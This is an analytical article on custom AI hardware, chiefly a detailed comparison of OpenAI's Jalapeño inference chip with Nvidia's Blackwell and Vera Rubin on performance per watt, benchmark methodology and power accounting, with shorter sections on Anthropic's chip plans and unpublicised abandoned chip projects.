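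A chip of its own may give Anthropic more leverage over Nvidia than over Broadcom. Broadcom helps make Google's TPUs, may be designing Anthropic's chip, and will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in its filing for a stock-market listing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

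Anthropic hopes that its Claude models will shorten the work of designing a chip. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that the company has promoted this to investors, and Anthropic's job advertisements mention training Claude to test chip designs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) reports that a team of 15 is using Claude and expects to finish faster than Nvidia or AMD would. But this comparison relies on estimates of how those companies work, and nobody has measured equivalent projects.

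The threshold formula can be used to estimate the effect of such a saving. In the 30-month schedule, architecture and detailed design take 19 months, and manufacturing, testing and installation take the other 11. If AI halved only the design time, the project would take just under 21 months and the threshold would fall from 2.3 to 1.8. But Nvidia can use AI in its design work too, and if this raised the yearly improvement in commercial chips from 1.4 to 1.6 times, the threshold would rise to 2.2.

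### Abandoned projects

Custom chips look safer than they are because companies publicize the chips they launch but seldom announce the ones they drop. Meta's cancellations, for example, became public through reporters. Suppose 20 companies each start a chip and 5 succeed, a success rate of 25%. If all 5 successes but only 5 of the 15 failures become public, an observer would see 5 successes in 10 attempts and estimate the rate at 50%.

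Many attempts to build custom AI chips are little known. Jouppi and colleagues report that after Google announced its first TPU, venture investment in chips for neural networks grew to about $3 billion a year across more than 100 start-ups. Intel bought the start-up Nervana in 2016 and ended work on Nervana's chips in 2020, after buying another chip start-up, Habana. Few of the other start-ups have a product in public benchmarks.

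All five programmes compared here also belong to very large companies, which can absorb a failed chip and try again. A smaller company might have had to stop after a first attempt like Meta's. Companies can keep successful chips secret as well as failed ones, and Google used its first TPU for more than a year before announcing it. But a company with a working chip usually has a reason to publicise it eventually.

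## OpenAI's Jalapeño against Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Jalapeño, the inference chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom, does more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell in the tests OpenAI has published. The comparison with Vera Rubin is much closer, and Rubin began reaching customers before OpenAI had installed any Jalapeño chips.

### From the first hire to late 2027

Most of these dates come from Shan and colleagues, but the date for the first concept comes from a slide described in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

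| Date | Jalapeño | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team | |
| Late 2024 | First concept of the architecture | |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom announce their agreement | Tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | |
| June 2026 | Unveiling | |
| July 2026 | | CoreWeave publishes early results |
| August 2026 | First results | First systems reach customers |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of installation | |
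| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output | |

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom expected to finish installing their hardware by the end of 2029, according to Fortune (2025). That schedule covers several generations of chips, starting with Jalapeño.

When OpenAI unveiled the chip in June, it said it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count 16 months from the first hiring, while ServeTheHome reports that the nine months began with the first RTL, the code in which engineers describe a chip's circuits. Counting back nine months from November 2025 suggests that OpenAI started writing that code in about February 2025, after some seven months of building the team and choosing the architecture.

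*Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, supports this reading. According to the interview, AI helped compress "parts of the development cycle" to nine months. Lorica had also heard a figure of 19 months, which matches neither starting point.

OpenAI partly credits its own models for the project's speed and says they also helped shrink the matrix-multiplication circuits by 10%. Nobody ran the same project without AI, so the time the models saved is unknown.

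### News since September

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any Jalapeño chips were serving customers. It was still in talks about putting about 300 MW of them in SB Energy's data centre. Shan and colleagues had written in August that OpenAI's next goal was 100 MW and that it would gather reliability data with data-centre partners through January.

A lack of power and buildings may delay installation more than manufacturing does. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that his company could ship "significantly more" AI chips than it was forecasting, but he wondered whether customers would install them on time. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, reports that Tan gave the availability of data-centre sites as one reason for the cautious forecast, along with unpredictable supplies. He was talking about all of Broadcom's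 AI chips, not only Jalapeño.

OpenAI told Axios in August that it had no plans to offer the chip to others. A month later it left open the possibility of a wider release, but expected to be busy meeting its own needs for a long time, according to Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*.

OpenAI has given no date for its second-generation chip. ServeTheHome reports that this chip is meant to improve performance per watt, and the third to make very fast responses affordable. The revised version of the first chip will come sooner, and Shan and colleagues estimate that its performance per watt will be about 25% higher than that of the version OpenAI tested.

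### A small chip with fast memory

Jalapeño has half the rated power of a GB300 and almost twice the memory bandwidth. The table shows the revised chip's peak speed, and the last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power | 700 W | 1,400 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Peak 4-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 13,400 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
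| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 15.4 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Peak speed per rated watt, trillion operations per second | 19.1 | 10.7 | 15.2–19.4 |
| Bandwidth per rated watt, gigabytes per second | 22.0 | 5.7 | 8.3–10.7 |

The higher Rubin figures per watt assume that the chip keeps its full speed at the lower power setting, which it probably doesn't. Even by those figures, Jalapeño has at least twice Rubin's bandwidth per rated watt, and it has nearly four times the GB300's. Its advantage in peak arithmetic is smaller, and it may have none over Rubin.

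Part of Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 comes from its HBM4 memory, which Rubin also has. Shan and colleagues therefore consider a comparison with Blackwell alone incomplete and somewhat unfair.

Chips also generate tokens more slowly than their memory bandwidth alone would allow. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes OpenAI's calculation for a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up about half a terabyte at 4 bits per parameter. A rack of 128 Jalapeños has more than 1,000 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so it could in principle read the whole model over 2,000 times a second. On Kimi K2.5, a model of that size, OpenAI measured at most 694 tokens per second for one user. The chips spend much of the remaining time waiting for data to arrive or for other chips to finish.

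OpenAI tried to shorten those waits by dividing the chip into 64 slices, each with its own cores and a nearby share of the memory, and adding a fast separate network for the slices' most frequent exchanges. In a GPU, data takes a longer path through a memory system that all the cores share. GPUs hide the delay by giving each core a lot of work at once, which is harder with only a few users.

Jalapeño's design makes programming harder because it depends on fetching data before a core needs it, which Shan and colleagues note makes the chip's speed less predictable. OpenAI uses its coding models to search for arrangements that work well. It reports that for some parts of the model GPT-OSS, the resulting code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by its human experts.

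### One pool of chips for both phases

Nvidia and AMD get much of their efficiency by running prefill and decode on separate pools of chips. OpenAI runs both on the same Jalapeños, because the balance between prefill and decode changes through the day and as people find new uses for the models.

Suppose an operator splits 100 chips evenly between prefill and decode, and the work then changes so that prefill needs 70% of the computing. The 50 prefill chips can handle only 71% of the requests that all 100 chips could handle in a single pool. About 29 of the decode chips sit idle but still draw some power.

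A single pool also avoids sending the key-value cache across the network between the two phases. Shan and colleagues accept that separate pools can still do better when demand is large and steady. OpenAI has given up some efficiency on any one mix of work so that it can handle many different mixes. That is a reasonable choice for a chip that will run models trained after its design was finished.

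### The three public tests

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, using requests with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. It divided each chip's output by its rated power, using the best public results as of July 2026 for Nvidia's chips. In the main comparisons, all the chips ran without multi-token prediction.

The table gives Jalapeño's results relative to each rival. The per-chip column is calculated from OpenAI's figures and the power ratings.

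| Model | Rival | Peak output per rated kilowatt | Peak output per chip | Output per rated kilowatt at the rival's fastest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.11 | 54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 104 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 56 |

At each chip's fastest setting, Jalapeño also finished a DeepSeek R1 request sooner, in 1.65 seconds compared with 5.99 on the GB300.

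TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* accuses OpenAI of some cherry-picking for reporting output per kilowatt but not per chip. TechRadar puts the GB300's lead per chip at 20–25%, while OpenAI's data give 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi K2.5. But a company with a fixed supply of power can install more of the smaller Jalapeño chips, so output per kilowatt is the more useful measure for OpenAI. TechRadar's better point is that OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS, the model on which Jalapeño had its largest lead at peak output.

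Jalapeño's lead over the same GB300 was smaller on the larger model. OpenAI says the lead grew instead in internal tests with its own frontier models. That is possible, because the team designed the chip with those models in mind, not the three public ones. Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* presents this kind of joint design as central to OpenAI's strategy. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim about the tests, since only OpenAI can run those models on both kinds of hardware.

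Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that Jalapeño answered school mathematics problems as accurately as Nvidia's chips did. They did not run the full set of tests, and OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The evidence is therefore stronger than a company's own claim but weaker than an independent test.

### Where the 104-fold lead comes from

Jalapeño leads by 54 to 104 times only when its rival runs at its top speed per user. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300's top speed was 169 tokens per second per user. At that speed it produced 118 tokens per second per rated kilowatt, about 1% of its peak output per kilowatt. Jalapeño's top speed was 700, so at 169 it could still serve many users at once and produced 12,258 tokens per second per rated kilowatt, 62% of its peak.

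The two effects multiply:

1.67 (lead at peak output) × 62 (62% of peak against 1%) ≈ 104

The GB300 was probably serving a single user at that point. One request of about 9,000 tokens in 5.99 seconds is roughly 1,500 tokens per second, and OpenAI's figures imply 165 tokens per second for each chip. One user would therefore occupy the equivalent of about nine GB300s, close to a standard group of eight. Shan and colleagues state that the GB200's fastest setting on GPT-OSS was a single user.

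Few operators would run a GB300 this way, because multi-token prediction lets it serve many more users at the same speed. OpenAI also tested DeepSeek R1 with the feature on for the GB300 and off for Jalapeño. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño's lead at peak output fell to about 1.5 times and that its requests finished 2.2 times sooner. Tom's Hardware gives 8.6 times as the smallest of OpenAI's leads at the GB300's fastest settings, a figure that probably comes from this test.

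### DeepSeek R1 per chip, per rated watt and all-in

Tom's Hardware took the GB300's all-in figure of 2.55 kW from an appendix that also gives 1.18 kW for each Jalapeño. Tom's Hardware reports that using all-in power narrowed Jalapeño's lead.

On DeepSeek R1, those all-in figures should widen Jalapeño's lead from 1.67 to 1.80 times, because a GB300 has exactly twice Jalapeño's rated power but 2.16 times its all-in power. OpenAI's online appendix uses only rated chip power, so it can't settle the conflict. Tom's Hardware may have been describing the GPT-OSS test, where the rival was a GB200. SemiAnalysis estimates that chip's all-in power at 1.87 kW, which would cut Jalapeño's lead in that test from 1.9 to about 1.8 times.

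The figure of 1.18 kW also looks low. Shan and colleagues put the combined power of a Jalapeño rack and its host rack at roughly 160 kW for 128 chips, or 1.25 kW per chip, not counting cooling outside the racks. A figure of 1.18 kW is possible if it uses the 550 watts OpenAI measured for each chip instead of the 700-watt rating. The GB300's 2.55 kW is 1.8 times its rating and looks like the power an operator would reserve. If so, the two figures don't measure the same thing.

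Adding facility overhead at a PUE of 1.25 to the rack power brings Jalapeño to about 1.56 kW. The table applies each choice to the same DeepSeek R1 results, counting both prompt and answer tokens.

| Measure | Jalapeño, tokens per second | GB300, tokens per second | Jalapeño relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 13,700 | 16,500 | 0.83 |
| Per kilowatt of rated chip power | 19,600 | 11,800 | 1.67 |
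| Per kilowatt all-in, with Jalapeño at 1.18 kW | 11,700 | 6,500 | 1.80 |
| Per kilowatt all-in, with Jalapeño at 1.56 kW | 8,800 | 6,500 | 1.36 |

A full 100 MW site could hold 39,200 GB300s and produce about 650 million tokens per second. The same site could hold 64,000 Jalapeños at 1.56 kW each and produce about 880 million, or 84,700 at 1.18 kW each and produce about 1.17 billion. Jalapeño's output is therefore about 1.35 to 1.8 times the GB300's, and the ratio depends more on the equipment around the chip than on which of two OpenAI test models is used. With multi-token prediction on the GB300, the lower ratio would fall to about 1.2.

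### The comparison OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Vera Rubin, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* pointed out. Shan and colleagues compared the two using Rubin results that CoreWeave and Nvidia had published in July, in which Rubin used multi-token prediction, while Jalapeño ran without it. They found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin and almost the same number per dollar of total cost.

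If Jalapeño produces more than Rubin per watt but only the same per dollar, it must cost more per watt. This is surprising, because OpenAI doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on it. One reason may be that a megawatt can power more Jalapeños than Rubins, and each needs its own HBM4, packaging and network links. The extra cost can be worthwhile for a company short of power.

OpenAI's own results suggest that Jalapeño's lead over Rubin doesn't hold at every speed. Ibarra and colleagues found Rubin about twice as efficient as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens per second per user, with multi-token prediction on both. At peak output, Jalapeño was about 1.5 times as efficient as a GB300 with multi-token prediction. Together, these results would make Rubin about a third more efficient than Jalapeño at low speeds.

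That estimate is rough because OpenAI counted prompt tokens and divided by rated chip power, while SemiAnalysis counted only output tokens and divided by all-in power. InferenceX normally leaves out the power used by prefill chips when a system runs prefill on separate chips. If SemiAnalysis followed that rule for Rubin, its comparison understates Jalapeño's lead, since all of Jalapeño's chips handle both prefill and decode.

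The specifications are consistent with the rough estimate. Nvidia's figures imply that each Rubin chip draws 2.5 kW all-in, if Nvidia's power-management software works as advertised. Per all-in kilowatt, Rubin would then have 1.2 to 1.6 times Jalapeño's peak arithmetic speed, and Jalapeño would have 1.3 to 1.7 times Rubin's memory bandwidth. Jalapeño should therefore do best at generating answers quickly for a few users, and Rubin at processing long prompts or very large batches.

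### How much the software could still change

Jalapeño and Rubin were both running early software in the summer of 2026. Jalapeño's output more than doubled at some speeds in under two weeks, and Shan and colleagues expect Rubin's to improve too. They think OpenAI's software has progressed faster. Part of their reasoning is that Nvidia had not yet let them test Rubin themselves, though Nvidia may have had other reasons to wait.

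Jalapeño does not yet use multi-token prediction. Shan and colleagues say the technique cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five, which would put Jalapeño well ahead of Rubin per dollar. OpenAI claims only that responses would come three to five times faster at the same efficiency. The gain at peak output is likely to be much smaller. Turning the feature on for the GB300 reduced Jalapeño's lead there from 1.67 times to about 1.5, so it raised the GB300's peak by only about 11%.

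No one has published results for Jalapeño on AgentX, the coding-agent test in which efficiency depends heavily on large caches. Shan and colleagues call the older test much easier to tune for. TechRadar calculates that Jalapeño has about 50% more memory per rated watt than the GB300, which should help. But it is not yet clear whether Jalapeño's software can manage those caches across hundreds of chips, which matters a great deal to OpenAI because it sells coding agents.

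### Nvidia's later Rubin figures

Jalapeño's results aren't comparable with Nvidia's later results for Rubin, which include the 30-fold gain over the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and the 11-fold gain on Kimi K3. Nvidia tested newer and larger models on different workloads, and its power figures for Kimi K3 were not chip ratings.

Both companies compare their chips with the GB300, but those comparisons don't give a reliable ranking of Rubin against Jalapeño. Dividing Rubin's multiple of 30 by Jalapeño's 1.5 would make Rubin 20 times as efficient as Jalapeño. Dividing Jalapeño's multiple of 104 on DeepSeek R1 by Rubin's multiple of at most 4 at a similar speed would make Jalapeño at least 26 times as efficient as Rubin. Both results are implausible, probably because the GB300 was near its speed limit in the tests that gave the largest multiples.

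The July results on DeepSeek R1 remain the best basis for comparing Jalapeño and Rubin, because both chips ran the same model with the same prompt and answer lengths.

### Whether Rubin has overtaken Jalapeño

Rubin reached customers at least several months before OpenAI's first installations of Jalapeño and more than a year before most of Jalapeño's planned volume. Rubin can also train models. OpenAI would need chips from Nvidia or another company for training even if Jalapeño were far more efficient.

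The public evidence doesn't show that Rubin has overtaken Jalapeño on performance per watt. Jalapeño is probably ahead for fast responses, while Rubin may be ahead for slow, heavily batched work. A first chip from a new team rarely does this well. But while OpenAI has a lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times over Blackwell, any lead over Rubin, the chip Jalapeño will actually compete with, is smaller and uncertain.

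The lead could disappear during production. Suppose the tested version matched Rubin's efficiency in August 2026, and the revised version is 25% better. If commercial chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, the best of them will be about 1.57 times as efficient as Rubin by the end of 2027. Jalapeño would then be 20% behind when most of its volume arrived. A less efficient custom chip can still be worth using if it is cheap, but Jalapeño may not be cheap per watt. Better software could make up the difference, and so could the second-generation chip if OpenAI can install it soon enough.

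Even a chip that has fallen behind could be useful to OpenAI. Analysts at TechInsights expect OpenAI to run new or heavily used models on Jalapeño where it clearly saves money, and to leave existing services on their current hardware. They also expect the chip to give OpenAI more bargaining power with Nvidia.

The clearest evidence on whether Rubin has overtaken Jalapeño would be AgentX results for production versions of both chips, running the same large model with multi-token prediction and counting the power of every rack. Rubin would be ahead if it won at the speeds OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI's orders will be harder to interpret, because a company short of computing power may install every chip it can get, even one it knows is second best.
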